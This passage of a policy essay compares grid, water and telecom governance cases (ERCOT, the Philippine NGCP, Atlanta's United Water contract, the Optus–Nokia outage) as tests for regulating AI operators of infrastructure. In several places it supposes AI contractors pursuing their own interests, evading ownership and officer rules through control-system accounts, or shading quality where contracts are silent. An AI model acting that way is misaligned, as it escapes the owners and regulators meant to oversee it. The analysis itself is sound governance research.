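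The four dissenters agreed that ERCOT is a governmental unit and that complaints must go first to the commission, but they rejected immunity (Supreme Court of Texas, *Case Summaries*, 2023). They objected that the court had never before given immunity to a "purely private entity" (JD Supra) and wrote that the decision "undermines public trust" (Curriden, *Texas Supreme Court*, 2023). A lawyer for CPS had argued that the legislature had passed up many chances to make ERCOT part of the government (The Texas Tribune, *Texas Supreme Court will decide whether ERCOT should be immune from lawsuits*, 2023). The majority answered that ERCOT is accountable to the state, and that the legislature, which answers to voters, was dealing with ERCOT's failings.

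ERCOT's immunity complicates the case for banning AI personhood so that victims always have a person or company to sue. ERCOT is a private corporation run by people, yet those harmed in the February 2021 winter storm cannot bring ordinary damages suits against it. A state that supervised an AI-run grid operator as closely as Texas supervises ERCOT might give it the same protection. An ordinary contractor such as LUMA would have a weaker claim to immunity, because its powers come from a contract and ERCOT's come from a statute.

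### Why the arrangement has lasted

Texas kept ERCOT as its grid operator after the storm. The main law passed in response took effect in June 2021 and dealt largely with the owners of power stations and gas facilities, who must prepare for extreme weather and accept inspections. There was little dispute over having an operator that did not own the power lines.

The operator has no stake in the power stations it directs. ERCOT's side told the court that it "has no private interest". The requirement that the operator be independent is itself a limit on ownership, and it works because an operator that cannot profit from a power station has little reason to favour it when running the grid. But the limit does not reduce the operator's power. ERCOT's order at 1:50 a.m. would have cut off just as many people if ERCOT had owned half the power stations in Texas.

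A ban on owning power stations would make an AI operator more neutral in the same way, but the AI might have other interests in the grid. If it wanted computing time, for instance, it would benefit from cheap electricity. The Texas test would not cover that interest, because it requires independence only from producers and sellers.

Operators also follow published rules, so outsiders can check their decisions. ERCOT's highest alert applies when its reserves fall below 1,430 MW. They dropped to 1,377 MW at 1:18 a.m., and ERCOT declared the alert and ordered the first power cut two minutes later. The rules did not set the size of each later cut, so the operators had to judge whether 3,000 MW would be enough. An AI system could follow the thresholds at least as reliably as people do, but its judgement in the other decisions would be harder to assess in advance.

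Reviewing a grid operator's decisions takes much longer than making them. FERC and NERC's inquiry into the storm involved more than 50 specialists and over 400 requests for data, and finished nine months later. No regulator could have checked ERCOT's orders in the minutes before the relays tripped. Supervision still lets the state correct or replace the operator afterwards. If the commission withdrew ERCOT's certification, state law would require ERCOT to transfer its assets, whereas Puerto Rico's court cancelled LUMA's contract before anyone had chosen a successor.

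## The Philippine grid, where an ownership cap was met and concern remained

Texas requires its grid operator to be independent of anyone who produces or sells electricity, while the Philippines limits foreign ownership of public utilities to 40%. State Grid Corporation of China, which is state-owned, holds exactly 40% of the National Grid Corporation of the Philippines (NGCP), which runs the country's transmission network. Philippine officials have argued since 2019 about whether China could switch off the power despite the cap.

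### Two ownership limits

A 2001 law let private companies operate the grid. The government chose a concession over a sale, so a state company, the National Transmission Corporation (TransCo), kept title to the lines and substations. Private investors took on only the duty to operate, maintain and expand them, according to NGCP. State Grid's group won the 25-year concession in 2007 with a bid of $3.95 billion. A rival group that included San Miguel, a Philippine conglomerate, bid about 1% less, according to the Daily Tribune editorial *Our grid has a China problem* (2026).

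NGCP took over the grid in January 2009. Two Filipino companies each held 30% and State Grid held 40%, according to the Inquirer's *In the Know*. Congress had given NGCP a franchise, or licence to transmit power, in *Republic Act No. 9511* (2008). The franchise lasts 50 years and requires Filipino citizens to own at least 60% of NGCP's capital, according to Jur.ph's *Q&A (Republic Act No. 9511)*. Beyond its rule on shares, the constitution limits foreigners' seats on a utility's board in proportion to their capital and reserves the executive and managing posts for Filipinos.

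The investors own none of the lines, and the foreign investor owns a minority of the company that runs them. Unlike PJM, NGCP operates the switches itself, so it has the control credentials. Neither ownership limit determines who within NGCP, or behind it, can use those credentials to send commands to the equipment.

NGCP's own history describes State Grid as the consortium's "technical partner". The cap means the Filipino shareholders can outvote State Grid, but it does not ensure that they have technical expertise. If they approved technical advice they could not judge, State Grid would have more real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, than its shares suggest.

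### What officials alleged

In October 2019 a government cybersecurity committee set up a working group on NGCP, as Manila Bulletin's *Gov't to look into security concerns over Chinese company's stake in NGCP* (2019) reported. The dispute reached the Senate the next month, during its budget debate. TransCo's president, Melvin Matibag, told senators there was a "possibility" that engineers in China could black out the country. They would use a remote operating system that a Nanjing firm had supplied, according to the South China Morning Post's *China can turn off the Philippine national power grid, officials say*.

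CNN then reported on an internal document that a government body had prepared for lawmakers. According to the document, only Chinese engineers had access to key elements of the system, and a remote shutdown on Beijing's orders was possible "in theory". Headlines such as KVIA's *China can shut off the Philippines' power grid at any time* left out that qualification, which Citizen Digital's *China can shut off country's electricity at any time* included further down. The chair of the Senate's energy committee spoke of "a single switch", and Ng (2019) put the phrase at the top of *China can shut off entire Philippines power grid whenever it wants*.

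Energy Secretary Alfonso Cusi told GMA News Online that a remote shutdown was conceivable given the grid's "digital nature", though he was careful to say "potentially" twice. That reason would apply to almost any modern grid, whoever held shares in its operator, so it is weak evidence about State Grid in particular. The claim that only Chinese engineers could run key systems is more specific, and an inspector could have checked it.

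Senators also heard that the Philippines could restore power within 24 to 48 hours of a remote shutdown, according to a news report that the ASEAN Centre for Energy reposted. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim about Chinese engineers, because Filipino staff who could not operate key systems would struggle to restart the grid in two days without help.

The estimate may also be optimistic. In January 2024, power stations failed on the island of Panay, and people there had no electricity for three days, although nobody was trying to keep it off. In May 2026, major lines tripped on Luzon, the largest island, affecting about 3.9 million customers, according to a congressional resolution. The causes and the blame were in dispute. Nobody is known to have deliberately shut down the Philippine grid, through State Grid or otherwise. The Daily Tribune, which wants China out of the company,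 concedes in an editorial that nobody has proven that a secret kill switch exists.

### What NGCP answered

NGCP's chief executive, Anthony Almeda, replied that State Grid was only a technical adviser, and China's foreign ministry called the concerns "completely groundless", according to ISEAS (2019), a research institute in Singapore. *China could use Trojan horse tactic against Philippines, senator says* (Robles) reports that the ministry also said the Philippines operated the grid and the Chinese partner offered technical support. Both Almeda and the ministry acknowledged that State Grid had a technical role but denied that it amounted to control.

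NGCP also answered the point about remote access. It said that its virtual private network, a protected connection that lets people reach the company's computers from elsewhere, was disconnected from its supervisory control system. Control rooms use that system, a form of operational technology, to monitor and switch substations. According to The Philippine Star's *NGCP* (2023), the company said in 2023 that its corporate network was completely separate from the control system and that its security measures made "unsupervised direct remote access impossible".

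If this is accurate, nobody in China could simply log in and open the switches. But the wording leaves room for supervised access, which suppliers of such systems often need for repairs. A supplier might also affect the equipment through a software update without logging in to the control room, and officials elsewhere have worried about this with foreign-made solar equipment. To assess either route, an inspector would need the list of accounts, records of who used them, and the procedure for installing the supplier's updates, none of which are in NGCP's share register.

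### Who may inspect the control room

TransCo owns the grid but could not get the inspection it wanted. Matibag testified that NGCP was denying TransCo full access to the facilities, and Senator Risa Hontiveros cited the testimony in a resolution calling for a national security audit. Cusi criticised NGCP for refusing to open its control centre. According to BusinessWorld's *Energy chief slams NGCP for refusing inspection of control center*, TransCo proposed a vulnerability assessment and penetration test, in which specialists look for weaknesses and then try to break in. It wanted the test to cover the grid's telecommunications and software as well.

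Almeda answered in February 2020 that, under the law and the concession agreement, only the Energy Regulatory Commission could order an audit of how NGCP operated the system. He said NGCP could not accept an audit of system operations "as demanded by TransCo" (Lectura, Fernandez and Medenilla, 2020). Matibag told senators that the agreement did allow the government a full inspection. The commission's head, Agnes Devanadera, promised to hire an outside auditor and open the bidding within weeks, according to Ibañez and Quesada, two energy consultants who urged NGCP to cooperate.

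NGCP rejects the charge that it resisted scrutiny. In a letter to the editor, printed in the Inquirer as *False, inaccurate, misleading editorials on the NGCP*, it wrote that TransCo and another state body regularly inspected matters under the concession agreement, and that a government team led by national security officials had recently carried out a security audit. The audit did not end the dispute, and in 2025 a House inquiry was still examining who effectively controlled the grid. *Jing row revives Chinese grid fears* (Oliquino, 2026) reports that Representative Gerville Luistro cited company documents listing Chinese nationals in senior positions, including the chair of the board and the technical leadership.

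The dispute over inspection is better documented than the alleged remote switch and more relevant to ownership. Both sides accepted that TransCo, as owner, could inspect some things, but they disagreed about whether it could inspect how NGCP ran the system. Under Grossman and Hart's theory, the owner would decide a point the contract left unsettled. But NGCP occupied the control centre, so in practice its reading of the contract prevailed until a regulator or court ruled otherwise. Puerto Rico's agreement avoids part of this problem by expressly giving the owner a right to inspect, though on the operator's security terms.

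Luistro's evidence bears on the constitutional rule that reserves managing posts for Filipinos. She warned that foreigners in strategic posts could undermine the purpose of the safeguards. The technical posts matter more than the chair, because a technical chief may decide who gets an account on the control system, while a chairman has one vote among many and usually no account. NGCP says that Filipino engineers run the grid and that it needs no Chinese engineers in its control rooms. Both claims could be true even if a foreign manager set access policy, since that manager might never sit at a control desk.

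### The attempt to buy in

The government's main response was to buy shares. In January 2025, with President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. present, the state-run Maharlika Investment Corporation, which manages the country's sovereign wealth fund, signed a binding term sheet for 20% of Synergy Grid and Development Philippines. Synergy Grid is the listed company through which Filipino investors hold their side of NGCP. It has 60% of NGCP's voting rights but an effective ownership interest of 40.2% (RTVM, the presidential broadcaster, 2025), because other investors own part of the companies between it and NGCP.

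Maharlika would therefore have indirectly owned about 8% of NGCP (20% of 40.2%). It would also have received two seats on NGCP's board, which was to grow from 10 to 15 seats, according to the Daily Tribune's *Maharlika takes 20% NGCP stake* (2025).

| | Before the deal | If the deal had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Title to the lines | TransCo | TransCo |
| State Grid's share of NGCP | 40% | 40% |
| Maharlika's indirect share of NGCP | None | About 8% |
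| Maharlika's seats on NGCP's board | None | 2 of 15 |
| Who runs the control rooms | NGCP | NGCP |

State Grid's share would have stayed the same because Maharlika was buying new shares in Synergy Grid, on the Filipino side of the ownership. The deal would not have removed anyone's access to the control systems. Two directors could have asked for the access records and argued for tighter rules, which is useful when the owner of the lines cannot get into the control centre. But they would have needed six more votes to change anything.

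More Filipino ownership would have added little control, since Filipino shareholders already had 60% of the votes. If the company's staff had given anyone in China access that the majority disliked, the majority could have ordered them to withdraw it. So either there was no such access, or the majority did not know about it, did not mind it or depended on it, and buying more shares would not have changed that.

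The government had other reasons to buy in. The Department of Energy hoped the board seats would improve coordination and speed up delayed lines, and it calculated that finishing two Luzon projects on time would have cut electricity rates there by 1.47 pesos per kilowatt-hour. It also admitted that the investment fell short of what Britain did in 2024, when the state bought the whole company that operated its electricity system. That purchase changed who ran the control room, whereas the Philippine state was negotiating for a small part of a shareholder.

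Even that deal failed. Synergy Grid told investors that the two sides were still negotiating the detailed terms ten months after the signing (BusinessWorld, *SGP says talks with Maharlika ongoing*, 2025). Maharlika was asking NGCP for more documents (Daily Guardian, *NGCP–Maharlika deal delay pushes closing to 2026*). In August 2026, Energy Secretary Sharon Garin still hoped the deal would close by the end of the year (Lelis, *Garin hopeful on MIC-NGCP deal closing*, 2026). By November, Synergy Grid had confirmed that Maharlika was no longer pursuing the 19.7-billion-peso investment (Lelis, *What NGCP loses in failed Maharlika deal*, 2026), though Maharlika called the deal "on hold" (Ta-Asan, *Maharlika to miss P35-billion investment target for 2026*, 2026).

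Meanwhile, relations with China got worse. On 15 October 2026 the Chinese ambassador, Jing Quan, said that Beijing could "easily win" if it used force against the Philippines, though he insisted it preferred peace. The remark revived fears about the grid. State Grid's share was still 40%, as in 2009, and the fixed cap made no allowance for the Chinese government becoming more hostile.

### Other remedies, and a cap for AI systems

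The state could try to buy out State Grid. The Daily Tribune's editorial cites American researchers' warning that some security risks could remain even then. A sale would remove State Grid's directors, but the grid would still run on the same equipment, and NGCP might still need the same suppliers to maintain it.

The constitution also lets the government temporarily take over certain public utilities in a national emergency. This is a step-in right, a power to take over operation from a contractor. It would put the state directly in charge of the control rooms, which buying a minority stake would not. But it would help only if the remaining staff could run and repair the grid without Chinese assistance, and officials and NGCP disagree about whether they could. In 2026 the regulator issued rules that let other companies build certain transmission assets. NGCP said it was weighing the rules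 against its rights under the concession and franchise, as the Inquirer's *NGCP weighs next steps on new ERC transmission rules* reported.

If a country applied the Philippine cap to AI legal persons, they could hold at most 40% of a grid operator, and people would have to hold the rest. An AI system could still be the operator's technical partner, whether it held 40% of the shares or none. The human shareholders could vote to withdraw its credentials, but they might not understand the grid well enough to know when they should, or be able to run it afterwards. The constitution's rule on managing officers addresses more of the problem because it restricts who runs the company as well as who owns it. But an AI system could get around a similar rule by having an account on the control system without holding a post in the company.

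## Atlanta's water system under a private operator, 1999 to 2003

The Philippine state has not taken its grid back from NGCP, so whether it could run the network alone remains untested. In January 2003, by contrast, Atlanta ended the largest water contract of its kind in the United States, 16 years early, and prepared to run the waterworks it had owned throughout.

### The bargain

In early 1997 Atlanta faced an 80% rise in sewer rates to pay for more than $1 billion of construction, according to *City of Atlanta's Reengineering and Contract Operations Program*. Mayor Bill Campbell ordered a search for savings in the water and sewer systems. That December the city signed a consent decree, a binding settlement, with Georgia's environmental regulator. Inspectors had found gaps in the city's monitoring, records and round-the-clock staffing by certified personnel, according to Clean Water Atlanta's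 *Drinking Water* (2003).

Five companies competed to run the drinking-water system. United Water, a subsidiary of the French group Suez Lyonnaise des Eaux, won a 20-year contract at about $21.4 million a year. The city had budgeted $42 million for the work, so it hoped to save up to $20 million a year and spend the money on repairs and construction.

United Water took over Atlanta's water system on 1 January 1999. *Atlanta water flows to United* (Campos, 1999) reports that the city kept title to two treatment plants and 2,400 miles of pipe but transferred 479 employees to the company. Only four stayed on the city's payroll, to help oversee the contract. About 250 employees sued over their benefits, and one supervisor expected 50 to 100 licensed operators to retire. The company had lined up licensed replacements from around the country in case they did.

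### Four years of disputes

United Water had based its bid on estimates of repair work that were far too low. It had assumed that 1,171 water meters would break each year, but 11,108 did, and it had 279 breaks in the water mains instead of the 101 it expected. These figures come from *What Can We Learn From Atlanta's Water Privatization*, published by Reason Foundation, which favours privatisation. The city didn't know exactly where its mains ran or what condition they were in, and it had refused to give any warranty. United Water knew the records were poor when it bid. It said it lost more than $10 million a year, nearly half its fee.

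United Water asked for about $80 million more for work it said the contract did not cover. It produced letters, signed by Campbell shortly before he left office, that approved over $10 million for past work and over $4 million a year for the next 17 years. Campbell's successor, Shirley Franklin, disputed the letters' validity, and the company dropped the claim.

In August 2002 Franklin sent the company a four-inch-thick binder of alleged failings and put it on 90 days' probation, as AccessWDUN's *Atlanta water provider begins probation period* (2002) reported. She complained of slow meter installation, slow repairs and neglected buildings. United Water had also collected only 94.2% of the money it billed, below the contractual target of 98.5%, and agreed to pay the city nearly $9 million for the shortfall. The company spent more than $15 million on improvements, and Franklin later acknowledged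 "significant progress".

Customers complained of brown water and of notices telling them to boil it. The city's figures conflict. The Atlanta Department of Watershed Management's *Fourth Quarter 2004 Performance Report* (2005) counts 12 boil-water advisories and six violations of the Safe Drinking Water Act in 2002, while the department's *History* counts nine advisories. Its *Atlanta Water Quality Report 2002* lists no water-quality violations, only a lapse in monitoring one filter. Some of the six violations may have concerned monitoring or paperwork, which the Act also covers. The advisories are better evidence of poor service than the violations, though old mains would have caused some advisories under any operator.

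A city audit in January 2003 found that the contract was saving $10 million a year, half of what the company had promised. Little of that money was spent on the pipes. Reason Foundation's *Atlanta: Pulling the Plug on Water Deal a Mistake* reports that the city council had begun charging the water system a franchise fee of $9.8 million a year, which went into the general budget.

Franklin's team told the company to leave or be fired, and the two sides settled on 24 January. *Atlanta Ends Failed Water Privatization Deal* (Cox, 2003) reports that United Water agreed to pay $6 million and the city $1 million. Both gave up much larger claims. The city had wanted more than $23 million for uncollected bills, and the company had wanted at least $40 million for extra work.

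### Taking the system back

Atlanta now had to rehire hundreds of workers, inspect the plants and mains, and take over billing. Bennett (2003) reported in *Atlanta, water firm split* that officials expected the transition to cost at least $8 million and the city to have full control by mid-June. The city also needed about $800 million for new pipes, regardless of who ran the system.

The new Bureau of Water was to have 346 employees and a budget of $41.1 million, according to WaterWorld's *Atlanta forms new Bureau of Water, ends contract with United Water*. The city put the 2003 cost under United Water at $40.6 million, which is nearly twice the company's fee and so presumably includes other expenses. In CorpWatch's *US: Privatized Water Deal Collapses in Atlanta*, Jack Ravan, the official in charge, compares about $40 million a year under the city with $22 million in direct payments to the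 company. But United Water was charging less than it spent. Its fee and reported losses add up to more than $31 million, so much of the apparent saving had come from the company's shareholders.

The city was able to take the system back because people who knew it were still available. Chris New, one of the four employees the city had kept in 1999, became the bureau's director. His nine senior managers had a combined 166 years of experience with Atlanta's water. By then, 216 of United Water's 300 workers were former city employees.

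The company had started with 430 employees, all but 11 of them from the city, and nearly half of those 419 were gone within four years. If they had kept leaving at the same rate, about 15 would have remained when the contract expired in 2019. Departures might well have slowed, but an owner can still lose the staff it would need to resume operation long before a 20-year contract ends. This might happen sooner with an AI contractor that replaced the control-room staff and maintenance planners in the first few years, because the owner would have fewer people to rehire.

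Service seems to have improved after the change. The department reported no boil-water advisories or Safe Drinking Water Act violations for 2003, or in its figures up to February 2005. United Water ran the system for the first part of 2003, so it deserves some of the credit for that year. The meter-reading rate stayed at 60% through 2003 and rose to 96% only after the city hired an outside firm in September 2004 to read the meters. Atlanta had taken back operation of the plants and pipes, but it still used a contractor for meter reading, where results are easy to count.

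### Quality shading

Meter reading is easy to check, but much of the work that keeps a water system sound is not. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why this matters when governments hire private contractors. A contractor on a fixed fee keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong incentive to cut costs, including in ways that harm quality but that the contract does not mention. This is often called quality shading.

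Suppose a waterworks spends $600,000 a year on a crew that tests the underground valves used to isolate a burst main. Without the crew, repairs take longer and cost the city and its customers $900,000 a year. The contract sets targets for water purity and billing but doesn't cover valves.

A city that counted both amounts would keep the crew, because dismissing it would lose $300,000 overall. The contractor would dismiss it and gain $600,000, while the city and its customers bore the $900,000 loss. A penalty for slow repairs would change this only if the contractor expected to pay more than $600,000. The city could instead offer $750,000 a year to keep the crew, which would leave each side $150,000 better off than if the crew were dismissed. But the city would first have to notice that the contractor planned to dismiss the crew, and it might object to paying for work it thought the fee covered.

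The same incentive can be useful. If losing the crew caused only $200,000 of harm, the contractor would be right to cut it, while a city manager who kept none of the savings might not bother. Hart and his co-authors also find that private contractors have a stronger incentive than government employees to improve quality. Their case against contracting out is therefore strongest where cost cuts can do serious damage that the contract cannot specify.

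Atlanta fits the theory only in part. United Water cut its staff by 30% in four years, and each cut reduced its losses. The slow repairs and neglected buildings are consistent with quality shading. But the city's own plan restored only 46 of the 130 lost posts, so the city evidently thought the system could run with far fewer people than in 1999. The shortfall in bill collection breached an explicit target, so it was not quality shading, and the city recovered money for it.

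In Hart and his co-authors' model, the private contractor can make cuts without permission because it owns the facility. United Water owned neither the plants nor the pipes, but it could cut staff because the contract gave it control of daily operations. Barring an AI contractor from owning a waterworks would therefore not prevent it from making similar cuts. An AI system could also check every maintenance task against every clause in the contract, and so find the tasks the contract doesn't protect more thoroughly than a human manager would. The city could use AI to make the same check before signing.

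### How typical Atlanta was

Most contracts for running public water systems have lasted longer than Atlanta's. Bennett reported that only about 6% of the American deals of the previous 20 years had returned to public operation by 2003. In a sample of 489 contracts, the Reason Foundation found that more than 90% of communities kept private operation when their contracts came up for renewal. Renewal is weak evidence of good service, though, because a city that no longer employs anyone who can run its plants may renew a contract it dislikes.

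Indianapolis had a better experience. In 1994 it hired a private group to run two modern wastewater plants. Between 1993 and 1994 the operating budget fell from $30 million to $17 million and staff fell from 328 to 196. Breaches of the limits on discharged water fell from seven to one. The city had measured the plants' performance before the contract, which ran for only five years and at first excluded the sewer network and billing. Inspectors can test the water leaving a treatment plant, so a contractor running one is less able to let quality slip unnoticed than a contractor maintaining thousands of miles of buried pipe.

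United Water's record in Camden, New Jersey, was closer to its record in Atlanta. The New Jersey State Comptroller (2009) audited its 20-year contract to run the city's water and sewers. The Comptroller attributed millions of dollars in losses to both weak supervision by the city and poor performance by the company, according to *United Water*, a campaign group's critical profile. The system lost 45% of its water between 2004 and 2008.

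The largest body of evidence comes from developing countries, where governments signed more than 260 such contracts after 1990. *Public-Private Partnerships for Urban Water Utilities* (Marin, 2009), a World Bank study, compared access, service quality, efficiency and prices across more than 65 large projects that served over 100 million people. It found the most consistent gains in efficiency and service quality, but private companies invested less of their own money than governments had hoped. *The failure of water utilities privatization* (Araral, 2008) examined whether private companies had relieved public budgets and run utilities more efficiently, and judged privatisation a failure.

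The two reviews agree more about money than about efficiency. Before-and-after comparisons can't settle the efficiency question, because governments often hire a contractor when a utility is doing badly, and the utility might have partly recovered anyway. The evidence supports neither a general case against private operation nor much confidence that a contract will protect work that nobody measures.

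### A certified person in charge

American water systems also have a safeguard that does not depend on the contract. Guidelines that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 1999 require states to make owners put each system under the "responsible charge" of a certified operator. The rule covers community systems and places such as schools and factories that have their own supply. According to EPA's *Operator Certification Guidelines Implementation Guidance* (2025), staff whose decisions about water quality or quantity affect public health must also be certified, and a certified operator must be available on every shift. A state without a compliant programme loses 20% of a federal drinking-water grant (EPA, 1999).

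Applicants must pass an exam, and states typically also ask for education and experience. For the highest of four classes, the Environmental Finance Center Network lists a high-school diploma or equivalent, 1,800 hours of further education and four years' experience, two of them in responsible charge. An AI system could probably pass the exam but could not meet education and experience requirements written for people. An AI contractor would therefore need certified humans, as it would in a grid control room.

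Those humans would need formal authority over operations. EPA's *Water Operator Hiring and Contracting Guide* (2020) defines an operator in direct responsible charge as someone with the authority to make operational decisions that affect water quality or quantity. An AI system whose chlorine settings no person could override would not fit that definition. If a certified operator could override the settings but approved nearly all of them, the arrangement would probably comply, although the AI system would hold most of the authority in practice. It is also unclear whether software counts as "personnel" under the requirement that decision-making personnel hold certificates. The owner would remain answerable in any case, since under the guide, hiring a certified operator does not remove the owner's legal responsibilities.

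The certification rule does little to preserve an owner's ability to take its system back. Washington State's Administrative Code lets the certified operator work off-site if they can be reached immediately at any hour and can start to act within two hours. Even keeping an operator on site around the clock would take only about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40. Atlanta planned for 346 people to run its system, so a contractor could comply with the rule while employing far too few people for the city to rebuild its department from them.

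## Telephone networks run by suppliers and the Optus emergency-call failure of 2025

In July 2009 the American mobile operator Sprint agreed to move about 6,000 employees to Ericsson, a Swedish maker of telephone equipment, which would run Sprint's networks for seven years. By comparison, Atlanta had transferred 479 employees to the company that ran its water system.

### Why operators handed over their networks

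A mobile operator buys its base stations, switches and software from a few manufacturers, whose engineers often know the equipment better than the operator's own staff. In 2009, operators were also handling growing demand for data, moving to internet technology and joining up networks they had acquired while trying to cut costs, as Fortune (2009) reported. A manufacturer could share its specialists and tools among many networks. Ericsson already managed networks with more than 275 million subscribers in total.

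Ericsson's *Sprint gains Network Advantage* (2009) valued the contract at $4.5 billion to $5 billion, or about $640 million to $710 million a year. That is roughly $110,000 a year for each employee who moved, so Sprint was probably paying mainly for labour. Ericsson took over running and maintaining the networks day to day and supplied the tools for managing them. Sprint still owned the networks, decided strategy and investment, chose the technology and suppliers, and dealt with customers.

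Ericsson announced that Sprint would keep "full ownership and control" of its network assets. Sprint did keep control of the major decisions, but Ericsson's staff now had operational control. The word "control" also mattered legally, because American law restricts who may control a radio licence.

When the contract ended in 2016, the two companies renewed only parts of it. Ericsson kept providing some support services, while Sprint took over the management of network service assurance (monitoring a network and keeping its services running), according to Telecom Ramblings' *Ericsson will continue to perform some managed services for Sprint* (2016). An operator can therefore take back at least the supervision of its network after seven years, even when thousands of its employees have moved to the contractor.

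### How a firewall upgrade blocked emergency calls

Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, belongs to Singtel of Singapore. Optus outsourced part of its network operations to the Finnish equipment maker Nokia in 2018, and much of the work moved to India, according to ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage*. On 18 September 2025, routine work on the network stopped hundreds of people from reaching Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. Optus's board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former director of the national broadband company, and published it that December.

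The job was to upgrade 18 firewalls, which filter traffic between parts of a network. Nokia's engineers had finished 15 without trouble, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). The sixteenth was at an exchange in South Australia. Engineers could upgrade this type of firewall without first isolating it (taking it out of use), and they had done so in all six earlier upgrades of that type.

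Optus made the first mistakes. Some of its network engineers missed planning meetings. After a remote briefing on 8 September, one engineer assumed that the firewall needed isolating, checked with a colleague, and a week later approved the step "to err on the side of caution". Isolation is safe only if someone diverts the traffic first. Optus told Nokia to lock the gateway that calls passed through, but did not clearly tell it to divert the calls. This account comes from the trade newsletter CommsDay, reprinted in TelSoc's *News and Events*.

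Nokia's operations centre in Chennai could have caught the omission. But on 17 September, its staff chose a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include a diversion, although they had used a newer one at the same exchange a few weeks earlier. Three Nokia engineers reviewed the choice, and none noticed the missing step. Nokia told Optus that the work would go ahead that night and received no reply. Nokia had also classified the job as both urgent and "no impact", so the job skipped a deeper engineering review. An inventory listed the firewall as low-risk, so the job also bypassed a senior approval board.

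The plan was for engineers to lock the gateway on the first night and do the upgrade on the second. If they had done both in one session, the gateway would have been locked for about six hours.

| Time on 18 September | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 12:30 a.m. | Nokia locks the gateway |
| Minutes later | A first alert goes off; Nokia puts it down to the planned work |
| About half an hour after that | A second alert goes off; Optus opens an incident and asks Nokia whether the upgrade explains it, but nobody investigates |
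| 10:13 a.m. | The first of five customers reports being unable to reach Triple Zero |
| 1:31 p.m. | South Australia's ambulance service alerts Optus, which tests emergency calls |
| 1:51 p.m. | Optus declares a major incident |
| 2:20 p.m. | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway; service returns within minutes |

The failure lasted nearly 14 hours, but Optus ended it only 49 minutes after the ambulance service called. Optus instructed Nokia to open the gateway, much as an engineer at PJM tells a utility to move a switch, and the speed of the repair depended on Nokia's staff being available to carry out the instruction.

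### Why nobody noticed

The problem was hard to notice because ordinary calls failed only briefly before the phones registered again through another gateway. An emergency call needs a fresh registration each time, so it could not use that connection. Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said two days later that the company's measurements had shown nothing abnormal and that it did not specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Schott found that Optus did monitor them, but only as a national total, which made a failure in a few states hard to see.

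Callers made 605 attempts to reach Triple Zero through the affected part of the network, about 44 an hour. Telstra, the rival company that answers Australia's emergency calls, could not see the failure either. Only 66 extra calls reached Telstra through other networks in 14 hours, fewer than five an hour across a large part of the country, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Telstra's displays also showed no noticeable drop in emergency calls from Optus.

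Some of the signs were clearer. The engineers missed a rise in call failures that appeared in their checks after the work. All five customers who complained described the fault correctly, but the call-centre staff were following a script about immediate danger and did not pass on any of the reports.

Phones are supposed to get around such a failure by "camping on", or connecting to any other network in range. Of the 605 attempts, 66 got through on rival networks, 84 got through by another route within Optus, and 455 (75%) failed. Schott traced part of the problem to a timer that limits how long a phone keeps trying before looking for an alternative. Optus had cut the timer from 600 seconds to 10 after the regulator raised concerns that one model of Google phone could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call. Other Australian networks allow between 150 and 600 seconds.

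A setting meant to help some emergency callers seems to have blocked others. Optus has since restored the 600 seconds, but Schott thinks the problem may extend beyond one company. Australian operators have shut down their 3G networks, so phones that once fell back on those networks now waste time searching for them, and even the successful calls often took 40 to 60 seconds to connect. Schott later told a Senate inquiry that the emergency-call system had not kept pace with newer networks (Lynch, 2026, *TelSoc Newsletter*). These weaknesses would have existed even if Optus's own employees had upgraded the firewall.

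### Who answered for it

Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, according to Information Age. By December the count was down to two deaths, both related to emergency calls that did not connect (Michael West Media, *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage*, 2025). Nobody can say for certain whether a connected call would have saved either person.

Schott found at least ten mistakes, some by Optus and some by its contractor, Nokia. Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose an incorrect method, according to RNZ's (2025) summary of the review. Optus accepted all 21 of her recommendations, and its chairman promised financial penalties and possible dismissals for staff the company held accountable (AAP). Schott advised against removing Rue, according to The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure*.

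The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, sued Optus Mobile in July 2026. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of the company's duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the point where the service receives them. The court can impose up to A$250,000 for each breach, a theoretical maximum of about A$251 million, but has yet to rule. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million over an outage in November 2023.

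ACMA did not sue Nokia, because the duties belong to the company that supplies the telephone service. Anything Nokia owes would depend largely on its contract with Optus. This is convenient for the public, since one identifiable company is answerable whoever did the work. But the regulator's penalties affect a contractor only if its client can recover money from it. An AI contractor would be in Nokia's position, and a client with a weak contract might recover nothing.

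In her review, Schott blamed the mistakes on carelessness towards a critical service and on poor discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity, a blog whose author says he is not a network engineer, objects that Nokia's staff carried out the procedure they had chosen exactly as written. The blog overstates this by saying that none of the ten mistakes involved a departure from process, since some engineers skipped meetings they should have attended. But it is right that the review leaves the most important choice unexplained, because Schott could not say why Nokia picked the procedure from 2022.

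She did look at the relationship between the companies, which she called transactional, and suggested that Optus consider a closer partnership for complex work. She noted that morale in the offshore operation seemed poor, which may discourage staff from questioning an instruction that looks wrong. Optus's internal auditors had already found many of the problems but lacked the standing to get them fixed.

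According to ChannelNews, the review found that Optus had lost effective control of its network operations, but the sequence of events suggests a more mixed situation. An Optus engineer decided to isolate the firewall, Nokia decided how, and neither company was clearly responsible for diverting the calls. An owner can use its residual rights of control only if it notices that a decision is open. In this case, a template in Nokia's files settled the open decision by default.

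An AI contractor might have done better at this point, because software can easily compare a new request with the six previous jobs and flag the difference. It could also have done what Nokia did, only faster. Three reviewers who read the same document with the same assumptions catch much less than three separate checks would, and three copies of one AI model would probably share even more blind spots.

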